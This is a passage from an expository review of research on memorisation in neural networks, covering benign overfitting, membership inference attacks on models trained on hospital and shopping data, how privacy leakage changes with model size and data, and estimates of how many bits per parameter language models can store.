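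Deep networks usually do worse than this theory's best case, and the random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did raise test error. *Deep lifts* (2026) describes this middle outcome as tempered overfitting. It gives a guarantee for networks whose parameters are drawn at random from the settings that fit the data, with no special training algorithm. When a fixed share of labels is wrong, the guaranteed error levels off with more data at a value proportional to that share, instead of shrinking to zero.

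### Rules and facts in one model

Theories of benign overfitting treat memorised labels as noise that a model would be better off without. But some labels might be worth remembering, such as the outcome of the 34-year-old with the metabolic disorder. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, therefore scored a model on both generalisation and memorisation.

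In this model, each example is a list of d random numbers. A simple linear rule sets the label of most examples, and a coin toss sets the label of the rest, a share ε called the "facts". The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts. The learner's generalisation error is how often its predictions on new examples disagree with the rule, and its memorisation error is how often it mislabels the facts in its training set. The facts look the same as label noise in the training data, so the only difference from earlier theory is that recalling them counts as success.

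When the number of examples n and the dimension d are both very large, the problem can be solved exactly for three learners: a linear model, a random-features model, and kernel regression, which is the random-features model with infinitely many features. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, no learner could get the generalisation error below 20.1%. The linear model reached 20.8% when trained on squared error with the best regularisation. The two kernel models it was compared with also reached 20.8%, so spare capacity did not help in learning the rule in this setting.

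The linear model had fewer parameters than examples and could not fit all the facts. No strength of regularisation gave it low error on both the rule and the random facts, because when it followed the rule closely it got about half the facts wrong. Random-features models improved on both as they grew, and their results quickly approached those of the infinite model, but only a sufficiently large one could recall every fact.

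Regularisation works against recall. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the models forgot more of the facts, while the error on the rule first fell and then rose. How much a kernel model has to give up depends on two numbers: μ₁², the strength of its linear part, which can represent the rule, and μ⋆², the strength of its nonlinear part, which can store facts. For squared error, the model learns the rule best when the penalty λ satisfies

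λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The nonlinear part acts as a built-in penalty on the rule, much as the irrelevant measurements shrank the coefficient on severity. With 10% facts, the bracket is about 0.94. The kernel for ReLU units, the most common kind, has μ₁² = 0.25 and μ⋆² ≈ 0.09, so λ has to be about 0.14, and the model fails to recall some facts. A kernel with the same μ₁² but μ⋆² ≈ 0.235 needs no added penalty. It recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel trained this way can. With a larger μ⋆², it still recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

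The two optima coincide only for squared error. With the hinge loss, another common training objective, reaching the lowest error on the rule always meant losing some recall. All these learners also improve slowly with more data. With a hundred times as many examples, their error on the rule falls by a factor of about 10, while the best possible method's falls by a factor of 100. It is not known whether any network can match that method and still recall the facts.

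Farné and colleagues then tested trained networks on CIFAR-10. The task was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts to memorise were the random labels on 1,228 car photographs, out of 6,144 training images. They trained a two-layer and a four-layer network with a similar number of parameters, froze everything but the output layer, and refitted that layer with different penalties. With a random, untrained network, the output layer that was best on new cats and dogs gave many of the cars the wrong label. Training the two-layer network reduced this conflict between generalising and memorising. With the trained four-layer network, the best output layer for cats and dogs also gave every car its assigned label.

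This is good evidence that a network with learned features can both memorise facts and learn a rule, but the test was easier than the theory's version. Every fact was a picture of a car, and no car followed the rule, so a network could separate facts from rule by recognising cars. That shortcut isn't available in the hospital example, where the exceptions look like the other patients.

### Necessary, helpful or a side effect

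A model that has to recall arbitrary facts needs more capacity than the rule requires, as the linear model's failure shows, but it doesn't necessarily need more parameters than examples. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 4,000 patients have the opposite outcome to the rule's prediction. A list of those patients takes about 1,140 bits, or 36 parameters of 32 bits each, so a network with far fewer than 4,000 parameters could in principle hold both the rule and the list. Over-parameterisation is strictly necessary only for the fixed-feature models, which can't concentrate their capacity on the exceptions.

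The case that spare capacity helps is stronger. Wider random-features models handled rules and facts better, which fits Arpit and colleagues' hypothesis that extra capacity keeps noise from interfering with real patterns. But the number of parameters isn't all that matters, since the four-layer network did better than a two-layer network of similar size. In Park and colleagues' experiments, however, deep, narrow networks memorised more with the same number of parameters, while shallow, wide ones often predicted new cases better at the same training accuracy.

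Experiments on simple arithmetic also suggest that fitting noise and generalising can compete inside a large network. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on arithmetic problems, some of which had wrong answers. Larger networks tended to generalise better under suitable training settings. They formed an internal structure that captured the arithmetic, but fitting the wrong answers partly suppressed this structure in the output. The networks also fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones, the reverse of what Arpit and colleagues saw on images.

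Another view is that extra parameters mainly make training easier, and the ability to store noise is a side effect. This probably explains part of why practical networks are so large. The most compact constructions need extremely precise parameter values, and gradient descent works much more easily when many settings fit. But easier training doesn't explain why the networks predict well. Zhang and colleagues found that random labels were almost as easy to fit as true ones, and concluded that easy training and good generalisation must have different causes. The guarantee in *Deep lifts* supports the same conclusion, because it doesn't depend on a good training algorithm.

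### From simple models to deep networks

In the linear and random-features models, the features are fixed before training. A very wide network can behave almost the same way, with each parameter moving so little that the network stays close to a linear model. Even then, Bartlett and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly, because it assumes data built from statistically independent components, and the network's features are not built that way. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the features of modern networks change during training. It proposes a theory for this regime in which harmless noise lies in a part of the network's fit that doesn't affect test predictions, similar to the weak directions in linear regression.

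The smallest-solution explanation is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST digits exactly with a kernel model and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a standard filter halved the error to 0.6%, even though the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. The size of the solution can help to choose among exact fits that use the same features, but it doesn't show which features are good. A deep network learns its features during training, and they may contain some of what it stores about individual examples, which a theory with fixed features can't represent.

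## Does adding parameters make membership inference easier?

A network trained on patient records can fit noise in them and still predict well for new patients, but its outputs for the training patients still contain that noise. Membership inference attacks exploit this difference in outputs. Extra parameters might widen the difference even while they improve accuracy. Researchers first examined overfitting as a possible cause of leakage, without varying the number of parameters.

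### Overfitting as the first explanation

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the shadow models that the likelihood-ratio attack later used. They trained a classifier on the shadow models' outputs to distinguish records each model was trained on from records it wasn't, rather than fitting bell curves as the likelihood-ratio attack does. They then applied this classifier to the target model's output for the record of interest.

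The attacker doesn't need real records to train the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues started from random records, changed a few entries at a time, and kept the changes that raised the target model's confidence. Each finished record took about 156 queries. With shadow models trained on these synthetic records, 90% of the people the attack flagged as members of a shopping dataset were members, compared with 94% when the attacker had real records. But the attack found only 53% of the members with synthetic records, compared with 99% with real ones.

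They attacked models that Google's and Amazon's online services had trained on several datasets. One dataset held discharge records from Texas hospitals, and the model had to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. Another held shopping histories grouped into between 2 and 100 types of customer. Half of the records in each test were members of the training set, so about 50% of records flagged at random would be members. The table gives results for the Google-trained models.

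| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 2 styles | 99.9% | 98.4% | 1.5 | 50.5% |
| Shopping, 10 styles | 99.9% | 86.6% | 13.3 | 55.0% |
| Shopping, 20 styles | 100% | 78.1% | 21.9 | 59.0% |
| Shopping, 50 styles | 100% | 69.3% | 30.7 | 86.0% |
| Shopping, 100 styles | 99.9% | 65.9% | 34.0 | 93.5% |
| Places visited | 100% | 67.3% | 32.7 | 67.8% |
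| Hospital procedures | 66.8% | 51.7% | 15.1 | 65.7% |

On the shopping data, the attack improved steadily as the gap between training and test accuracy widened. Across datasets, the gap and the attack's success were much less closely related. The model trained on places people visited had nearly the same gap as the model that sorted shoppers into 100 styles, but the attack on it was far less reliable. The hospital model had a smaller gap than the model with 20 shopping styles but leaked more.

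Leakage also depended on which service trained the model. With 100 shopping styles, Amazon's default settings produced a gap of 47 points, and 74% of the attack's flags were correct for the median style. Google's model had a smaller gap of 34 points, but 94% of the flags were correct for the median style. Shokri and colleagues concluded that overfitting was an important cause of leakage but not the only one, and that the type and structure of the model also mattered.

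Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, made the link with overfitting exact. Suppose the loss on any record lies between 0 and B. The attacker computes the model's loss on a record and guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B. Then

membership advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B

If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model is right. The attacker's advantage then equals the generalisation gap, which is 0.18 for the hospital's network. This attack is crude, since in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, 81 of every 180 people it flagged would be non-members.

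The formula gives only a lower bound: if a network has an 18-point gap, the best attacker's advantage is at least 0.18 and can be higher. There is no matching upper bound, which Yeom and colleagues proved with a training algorithm designed to leak membership. Like Song and colleagues' code, it adds made-up inputs with made-up labels to the training set. It derives them from each training record with secret keys, so an accomplice who has the keys and a person's record can regenerate them and check whether the network returns the right labels.

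The experiments used three keys and image networks of eight widths. On MNIST, the wider networks had a generalisation gap below 2 points, yet the accomplice's advantage was at least 0.98. Rigging the networks lowered test accuracy by only 1.4 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. The advantage jumped at a width of about 16 and hardly changed beyond it, so the attack needed only a certain amount of capacity.

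Like Song and colleagues' hidden faces, this doesn't show what happens when an honest hospital trains a large network that predicts well for new patients. Double descent makes that case common. Past the interpolation threshold, widening a network often narrows the gap between its training and test accuracy, which lowers the minimum leakage. Leakage could still rise, because a network can classify two patients correctly but with much higher confidence for the one in its training data.

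### A theorem for linear regression

Tan, Mason and colleagues (*Parameters or Privacy*, 2022) calculated how leakage changes with model size for linear regression. Suppose a hospital predicts a recovery score for each of n patients. Each patient has D independent measurements, scaled to have variance 1. The true score is a weighted sum of all D measurements, with small random weights that give the score a variance of about 1. The recorded score is the true score plus random error with variance σ². The model uses only the first p measurements, with one parameter for each. Like the model in the benign-overfitting example, it takes the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

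The theorem concerns an attacker who has a patient's measurements and the model's prediction but not the recorded score, such as an employer who has a person's blood results but doesn't know how well they recovered. An attacker who knew the recorded score could identify members with certainty at any model size above the threshold by checking whether the prediction matched it, because the model reproduces every training score exactly.

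For a training patient, the model predicts the recorded score, so its predictions vary as much as recorded scores do, however many parameters it has. The coefficients contain faint copies of the training patients' measurements, which a new patient's measurements match only by chance. With more measurements per patient, these chance matches cancel out more completely and the new patient's prediction moves closer to zero.

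Let s be the sum of the squares of the patient's D measurements and sₚ the sum over the first p, which are about D and p for a typical patient. When p is greater than n + 1 and at most D, and all three numbers are large, Tan and colleagues proved that both kinds of prediction follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances

training patient: σ₁² = σ² + s/D

new patient: σ₀² = (n/p) × [1/D + (1 + σ² − p/D)/(p − n − 1)] × sₚ

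The best possible attack compares the heights of the two curves at the model's prediction. When σ₁ is larger than σ₀, that means flagging the patient as a member if the prediction is further from zero than α, where

α² = σ₀² σ₁² ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) / (σ₁² − σ₀²)

and the attacker's advantage is

advantage = 2 × [Φ(α/σ₀) − Φ(α/σ₁)]

averaged over patients. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When σ₀ is the larger, the two swap roles and the attacker flags predictions close to zero.

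Take 400 patients, 20,000 measurements and an error variance of 1:

| Parameters | Typical size of prediction, new patient (σ₀) | Typical size of prediction, training patient (σ₁) | Attacker's advantage | Mean squared error on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 4.51 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 22.3 |
| 800 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 3.94 |
| 4,000 | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.49 | 2.18 |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 0.73 | 2.00 |

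With 20,000 parameters, α is about 0.40. About 78% of training patients have predictions further from zero than that, compared with 5% of new patients. With 4,000 parameters, these percentages are 60% and 12%.

Leakage does not rise steadily as parameters are added. Just past the interpolation threshold, at the peak of double descent, the model's predictions vary much more for new patients than for training patients, so an attacker can tell the two groups apart. At two parameters per patient, predictions for the two groups happen to vary equally and the attacker learns nothing. Beyond that point leakage rises again, and the attack approaches certainty. Tan and colleagues consider the range below two parameters per patient less interesting, because models there predict badly and few people would use them.

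The last column of the table doesn't support reading this as a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. A model that ignored the measurements and predicted the average score for everybody would have an error of 2. With these settings, no model past the threshold does better, and the 20,000-parameter model only matches it. Past the threshold, error falls as parameters are added mainly because predictions for new patients shrink towards the average. The calculation shows that training patients become easier to spot as parameters increase, but it isn't an example of a large model that predicts well.

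In this theorem, adding parameters also means giving the model more measurements per patient. Tan and colleagues ran three simulations that each relax at least one of these conditions. In one, 20 hidden factors determined the outcome, and extra measurements gave further noisy readings of the same factors. In another, a hospital reconstructed a patient's blood glucose over time from 128 irregular visits, and the attacker tried to tell whether the patient had visited at a particular time. The third used a random-features model, where extra parameters are new combinations of the same measurements. In all three, leakage rose with the number of parameters once the model was sufficiently over-parameterised. The third result matters most for neural networks, since widening a network doesn't add measurements either.

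### Penalties, fewer parameters and noise

Tan and colleagues found that regularisation made leakage worse for this linear problem, even though it is the obvious remedy for a model that fits its data too closely. When they added a ridge penalty, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, the best attacker's advantage never fell as the penalty increased.

The size of the effect depends on how many parameters the model has. According to their formulas, in the example above an extremely strong penalty raises the advantage from 0.00 to 0.26 with 800 parameters, from 0.49 to 0.52 with 4,000, and by less than 0.01 with 20,000. A ridge penalty shrinks the predictions for both training patients and new patients, and an attacker who knows roughly how strong it is can correct for the shrinkage. At 800 parameters, the penalty also removes the erratic predictions that had made new patients look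 like training patients.

A hospital may still benefit from such penalties. Shokri and colleagues tried the same kind of penalty on a neural network for the Texas hospital data. Without it, their attack classified 83% of records correctly and the network's test accuracy was 55%. A moderate penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 66% and left test accuracy at 56%. A penalty five times as strong cut the attack's accuracy to 52%, close to guessing, but test accuracy fell to 35%. On the shopping data with 100 styles, a moderate penalty raised test accuracy from 66% to 72% and cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77%.

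The settings differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Shokri's attacker knows the correct label and sees the network's confidence in it, so a penalty that stops the network from becoming extremely confident removes useful evidence. Tan's attacker doesn't know the outcome. The linear model also had almost nothing to learn from its measurements, whereas the shopping network was losing accuracy to overfitting.

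Removing parameters reduces leakage in the linear problem but increases error. Tan and colleagues found that keeping all the parameters and adding random noise to the model's predictions gave the same trade-off. To bring the advantage down from 0.73 to 0.49, for example, the hospital could cut the model from 20,000 parameters to 4,000, or keep them all and add noise with a variance of 0.18. Either way, the error on new patients is 2.18.

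Their formula adds the noise only to predictions for people outside the training set, which the hospital could do only by checking every query against its own records. This matters little here. If the hospital added the same noise to every prediction, the advantage would be 0.50 instead of 0.49, according to the formula for two bell curves.

### Wider networks that leak less

The same group returned to the question a year later with a model that can predict well and with real neural networks. Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, trained networks of many widths on three tasks:

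- **Shopping styles.** Two-layer networks sorted customers into 100 styles. Each network trained on 10,000 records.
- **Photographs.** Versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, with small random shifts and flips.
- **Translation.** Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, translated English sentences into German after training on 14,500 sentence pairs.

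The attack used a threshold on the network's loss. In the photograph and sentence experiments, each record had its own threshold, derived from shadow networks trained with and without that record. The shopping experiment used one threshold for all records.

The first comparison used each network from the point in training where it did best on held-out data, a common way to choose a model. Wider networks made fewer errors on new data but generally leaked more about which examples they were trained on. So the pattern in the linear theorem also appears in networks whose accuracy improves with size.

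Leakage also rose during training, often even after test error had levelled off, because the network kept reducing its loss on the training examples faster than on new ones. A hospital that monitored only the error rate on its 1,000 held-back records would then see no change while the attacker's evidence improved.

Tan and colleagues then let the stopping point depend on the width. Wider networks had lower test error when all were stopped at the same level of leakage, and leaked less when all were stopped at the same test error. This held in all three tasks, provided the chosen test error was low enough. A wider network reaches a given level of leakage after fewer passes through the data, but by then it has learned more that helps it predict new cases than a narrower network would have at that level.

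They interpret this to mean that larger networks memorise faster than small ones but learn the general structure faster still. This fits Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn shared patterns before they fit noise. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiments measured leakage and error and didn't examine the networks' internal workings. The trade-off itself doesn't depend on it.

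### What training on one record does

The theory in the 2023 paper is about logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model first computes a score, a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, and then converts it to a probability. A score of 0 means 50%. Tan and colleagues found a simple relation, exact for large problems, between a patient's score with and without that patient's record in the training set:

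score with the record = score without it + γ × (y − probability with the record)

Here y is 1 if the patient returned and 0 if not. Training on a record moves the score towards the recorded outcome, and γ, a number that depends on the whole problem, determines how strongly.

Suppose a model trained without a certain patient's record predicts a 50% chance that the patient will return, and the patient does return. Training with the record included raises the predicted chance to 60% if γ is 1, 84% if γ is 10 and 97% if γ is 100.

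For a ridge penalty of strength λ, their proof implies that

γ > (v/λ) × (p/n − 1)

where v is the smallest variance of the data in any direction, on their scale. If v and λ are both 1, then γ is above 10 with 11 parameters per example and above 100 with 101. As the number of parameters per example grows without limit, so does γ, and the probability for every training patient moves towards the recorded outcome. Predictions for new patients don't move in this way.

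They proved that, as the model grows, an attacker who uses a single loss threshold for everybody will eventually separate members from non-members perfectly. This holds at any fixed strength of the ridge penalty, including for data built for benign overfitting, which have a few strong measurements and many weak ones. For those data they also proved that, in the limit of a very strong penalty, the error on new patients falls as weak measurements are added, so a growing model can predict better while its training set becomes completely exposed.

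At any given size, strengthening a weak ridge penalty reduced the calculated leakage from this model, with some loss of accuracy once the penalty was strong enough. The same group found the opposite for linear regression. The two calculations use different losses and different data, and the attacker knows the outcome in only one of them, so neither result holds for ridge penalties in general.

### Why both results hold

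The apparent contradiction between "more parameters leak more" and "more parameters leak less" comes from what the researchers kept fixed as the model grew.

| Model | Kept fixed as the model grows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, Tan and colleagues (2022) | Exact fit to the training data | Leakage rises beyond about two parameters per example |
| Logistic regression, Tan and colleagues (2023) | Strength of the ridge penalty | Leakage approaches certainty |
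| Neural networks, 2023 | Rule of stopping at the lowest held-out error | Error falls and leakage generally rises |
| Neural networks, 2023 | Level of leakage | Error falls |
| Neural networks, 2023 | Error on new data | Leakage falls |

In the first three rows, the training does not compensate for the extra capacity. In the last two, the larger network trains for fewer passes. The formula for γ shows that a fixed penalty becomes weaker relative to the model as the model grows, so the theorem is consistent with the early-stopping experiments.

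The first three rows show what would happen at the hospital by default. Teams usually pick the model with the best held-out accuracy, and a wider network chosen this way will tend to expose more patients. To get the benefit in the last two rows, the hospital has to set an acceptable level of leakage and measure leakage during training. In the shopping and photograph experiments, this measurement took 50 shadow networks for every width. The hospital can then have a wide network that is both more accurate and more private than a narrow one, but only if it accepts less accuracy than the wide network could have reached.

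The 2023 paper reports the same advantage for wide networks under differentially private training, which is another way to limit a network. Tan and colleagues don't claim that this advantage holds for every regulariser or task, and they advise against relying on early stopping alone where privacy matters.

### Estimating leakage from the weights

Shadow models take a lot of computation to train, which is a problem for organisations that have to check many models. Trusted research environments, for example, are secure facilities where researchers work on sensitive data like health records and can't take anything out until staff have checked that it doesn't expose anyone. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) asked whether staff could estimate a network's leakage from its parameters, without any data.

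The parameters of each layer form a matrix, and a matrix has a list of singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. This list is the spectrum in the title. One summary of it is the stable rank:

stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest singular value)²

A matrix with 100 equal singular values has a stable rank of 100. If one value is 10 and the other 99 are 1, the stable rank is about 2, because a single direction dominates. A layer with a high stable rank spreads its effect over many directions.

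Preen and Smith trained 44 plain networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a tabular dataset with 58,310 rows, 180 numerical columns and ten classes. The networks had between one and eight hidden layers, with 512 to 4,096 units in each, and trained for 100 passes over the data. They used 64 shadow models to run the likelihood-ratio attack on every network. The attack's overall success is the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. The table gives the rank correlation between each of three quantities and how much the networks leaked.

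| Predictor of the attack's overall success | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Stable rank was the best predictor of leakage on both datasets. Larger matrices naturally have higher stable rank, and Preen and Smith suspect that in these experiments it is mainly a proxy for capacity. If so, the result indirectly supports the first half of the 2023 findings. The test accuracy results are also consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, the more accurate networks leaked more, and accuracy predicted leakage better than the gap did.

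The experiment can't show that capacity caused the leakage. Depth, width, learning rate and weight decay all varied together across the 44 networks, and every network trained for the same number of passes over the training data, the condition under which wider networks should leak more anyway. Preen and Smith also didn't test their predictions on networks left out of the analysis. Stable rank and the gap together explained 82% of the variation in overall success on CIFAR-10 and 62% on Volkert when they used the logarithm of the stable rank, but those figures are for the same networks they used to fit the formula.

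### Averages and the most exposed people

The results differ at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where the correlation between stable rank and the attack's success was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and −0.44 on Volkert. The generalisation gap was no better a predictor, with correlations of 0.04 and −0.34. Another summary of the spectrum, which combines its overall size with how quickly the large singular values fall off, had correlations of −0.55 and −0.41. Even together with the gap, it explained less than a fifth of the variation in the attack's success on either dataset. A network that leaks more on average is therefore not necessarily more likely to expose particular people with high confidence.

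Most of the evidence on network size concerns attack success averaged over records. Both theorems by Tan's group and the main experiments with networks measure this average, as membership advantage. The 2023 paper also reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and wider networks still had the better trade-off. But that test used a single loss threshold for every record. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, this kind of attack identified almost no members at stricter false positive rates, so the test is weak evidence about the most exposed records.

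Lukasik and colleagues found that as their CIFAR-100 classifiers grew, more images had memorisation scores near 0, but more also had scores near 1. A wide network can therefore have the same average leakage as a narrow one but expose a few people much more. If the hospital stopped training its wide network at an average advantage of 0.10, it could protect most patients better than a narrow network would and still leave the 34-year-old with the metabolic disorder easier to identify. The width experiments didn't follow individual records, so they can't show whether this happens.

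The choice of attack can also change a comparison. In Yeom and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-100, about 87% of the records their single-query attack flagged as training members were members, compared with over 99% for Shokri's attack. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) found the reverse order on CIFAR-100, but Shokri's attack was more precise on the Texas hospital data. A ranking of network widths based on one attack might likewise change under another. The best attack in the theorems avoids this problem by definition, but it requires knowing exactly how the model's outputs are distributed with and without the record. Real attackers have to estimate those distributions from shadow models, and the theorems don't show whether this gets harder or easier as networks grow.

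All of these networks were also small by current standards, and none was trained on more than about 50,000 examples. The experiments with different widths kept the number of examples fixed, so adding parameters also raised the number of parameters per example, and the two effects can't be separated. The formulas for linear and logistic regression depend mostly on that ratio. If it is also what matters in deep networks, training on more records could offset the effect of a wider network, and the relation between size and leakage could be quite different in language models trained on billions of words than in a classifier trained on 25,000 photographs.

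## Training runs that vary the amount of data and training time

To separate the effect of a network's size from the effect of its size relative to its training data, researchers need to vary both the number of parameters and the amount of data. They also need a measure of memorisation that is comparable across model sizes. For language models, data compression provides one.

### Counting memorised bits

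A language model assigns a probability p to any text, and a standard coding program can use these probabilities to store the text in −log₂ p bits. If the model has memorised the text, p is high and the code is short. The code is also short for text that any good model of English would find predictable, so Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, compared the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge:

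memorised bits = log₂ (p under the trained model / p under the reference model), or zero if this is negative

Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its discharge letters. One sentence takes 200 bits to store with a reference model and 60 bits with the hospital's model, so the hospital's model has memorised 140 bits of it. Morris and colleagues call this unintended memorisation. It is what Brown and colleagues call data memorisation, but measured for one text and one trained model instead of averaged over many possible datasets.

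One experiment measured how much a model can memorise by training on random data, which has no general patterns to learn. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They trained for a million steps on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries exactly 704 bits, and no string helps to predict another.

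Models trained on few strings memorised all of them. As the number of strings grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 strings. Across model sizes, this maximum was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Song and colleagues hid 18 bits of stolen data in every parameter of an image classifier by writing the data there directly, so a parameter can hold far more than ordinary training puts into it. The figure of 3.6 bits describes what gradient descent achieves, which is what matters for a hospital that isn't trying to hide data in its model.

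### What happens when text exceeds capacity

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text with duplicate passages removed. This time they used a reference model trained on a much larger collection that included the same passages, so the measure may slightly understate memorisation.

Memorisation again rose with dataset size until it reached the model's capacity. With still more text it fell, because the models replaced details of individual passages with patterns useful across many passages. Models trained on small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. Those trained on the largest datasets completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the remaining completions came from general knowledge of the language.

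The double-descent peak appeared where the information in the dataset matched the model's capacity. Nakkiran and colleagues had located the peak by the number of examples a training procedure can fit, and counting in bits makes that rule more exact. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces generalisation. This is plausible for their text models, but the arithmetic experiments below show that networks can generalise without running out of capacity.

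### Predicting membership inference

If memorisation depends on data relative to capacity, so should leakage. Morris and colleagues ran the simple membership attack that flags low-loss texts, and scored it by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of members found. Guessing by coin toss scores 0.5. For a model of fixed size, the score started near 1 for tiny datasets and fell along an S-shaped curve towards 0.5 as the dataset grew. The curve they fitted was

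F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))]

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and r is proportional to dataset size divided by model capacity. The printed formula has this ratio the other way up, but with the fitted constants that would make the attack fail on tiny datasets and succeed on enormous ones. With the ratio inverted, the formula has the right limits and closely reproduces the relative sizes of the datasets they used to test it.

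For that test they chose dataset sizes that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 in two models much larger than most of those used to fit the curve.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.534 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.657 |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.980 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.546 |
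| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.959 |

The law is accurate at the ends of the curve and less so in the steep middle, where it was off by 4 and 9 points. At 64 tokens per sequence, the predicted score for both models falls to 0.55 at about seven tokens per parameter. This is good evidence that the ratio of tokens to parameters matters more than model size, because a model with 12.6 times as many parameters leaked about as much when it trained on 12.6 times as much text.

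The law covers only the loss attack, though. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests two attacks on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 to 250,000 passages from Wikipedia. As the dataset grew, the loss attack's chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member fell from 0.583 to 0.542, close to the 0.5 of pure guessing. For a stronger attack, which looks at the tokens the model predicts wrongly, the chance fell from 0.870 to 0.724, so it was still quite effective on the largest dataset.

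### Storage per token in a large model

Meta's language model Llama 3, in its 8-billion-parameter version, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token. Even if every parameter stored a full 16 bits, the figure would be only 0.0085 bits per token, so the model can't have memorised most of its training data.

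The model also trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than 250 times the ratio at which the loss attack nearly fails. According to the law, an outsider using that attack would learn almost nothing about whether an average passage was in the training data.

Suppose the hospital fine-tuned the same model on 4,000 discharge letters of 500 tokens each. The model's 8 billion parameters can store very little relative to the size of the web, but they would have room for 14,400 bits per token of the letters, far more than any token contains.

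### Why estimates of capacity differ

Other researchers have measured capacity in other ways and found different numbers.

| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 3.6 |
| Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, by fine-tuning a whole model | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models* | Facts about invented people | About 2 |
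| Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.8 |

Some of the variation comes from what each study counts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. The wording of each biography varied, and they counted only the facts, which a model could also give when answering questions. Morris and colleagues counted every bit saved on every token, including partial knowledge of a string. A fact that a model can use in new contexts understandably takes more room than a string it only has to continue.

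Measured capacity also rises with training time, so the measurements are lower limits. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Tan, Du and Feng trained a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000.

The lowest figure comes from Song and Ye, who measured capacity in very small models, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. The models had to store only one label per example. Song and Ye also trained them with strong weight decay and dropout, both of which work against memorisation.

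Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the proportional rule. They trained one-layer models on random facts such as "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times and searching thoroughly over training settings. The width a model needed to memorise N facts grew only as the logarithm of N, for N between 45 and 49,920. They attribute the proportional results of earlier studies to short training and limited tuning.

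The criticism of short training is fair, but the result is weaker evidence against a fixed number of bits per parameter than it seems. The parameter count that grows roughly as (log N)² excludes the embedding table, which holds a list of trained numbers for every person, place and relation and grows with the number of facts. Random facts can't be compressed, so as N grows, (log N)² parameters of ordinary precision can't hold them all, and the table must hold much of the information. If the table has one entry for every few facts, its size and the information in the facts both grow as N log N, as they would with a fixed number of bits per parameter.

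Tan, Du and Feng also measured LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen model. Organisations often share an adapter without sharing its training data. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. If the hospital trained a million-parameter adapter on its 4,000 letters, the adapter could hold 1 to 1.7 bits per token, at least 500 times as much as the 8-billion-parameter model could hold per token.

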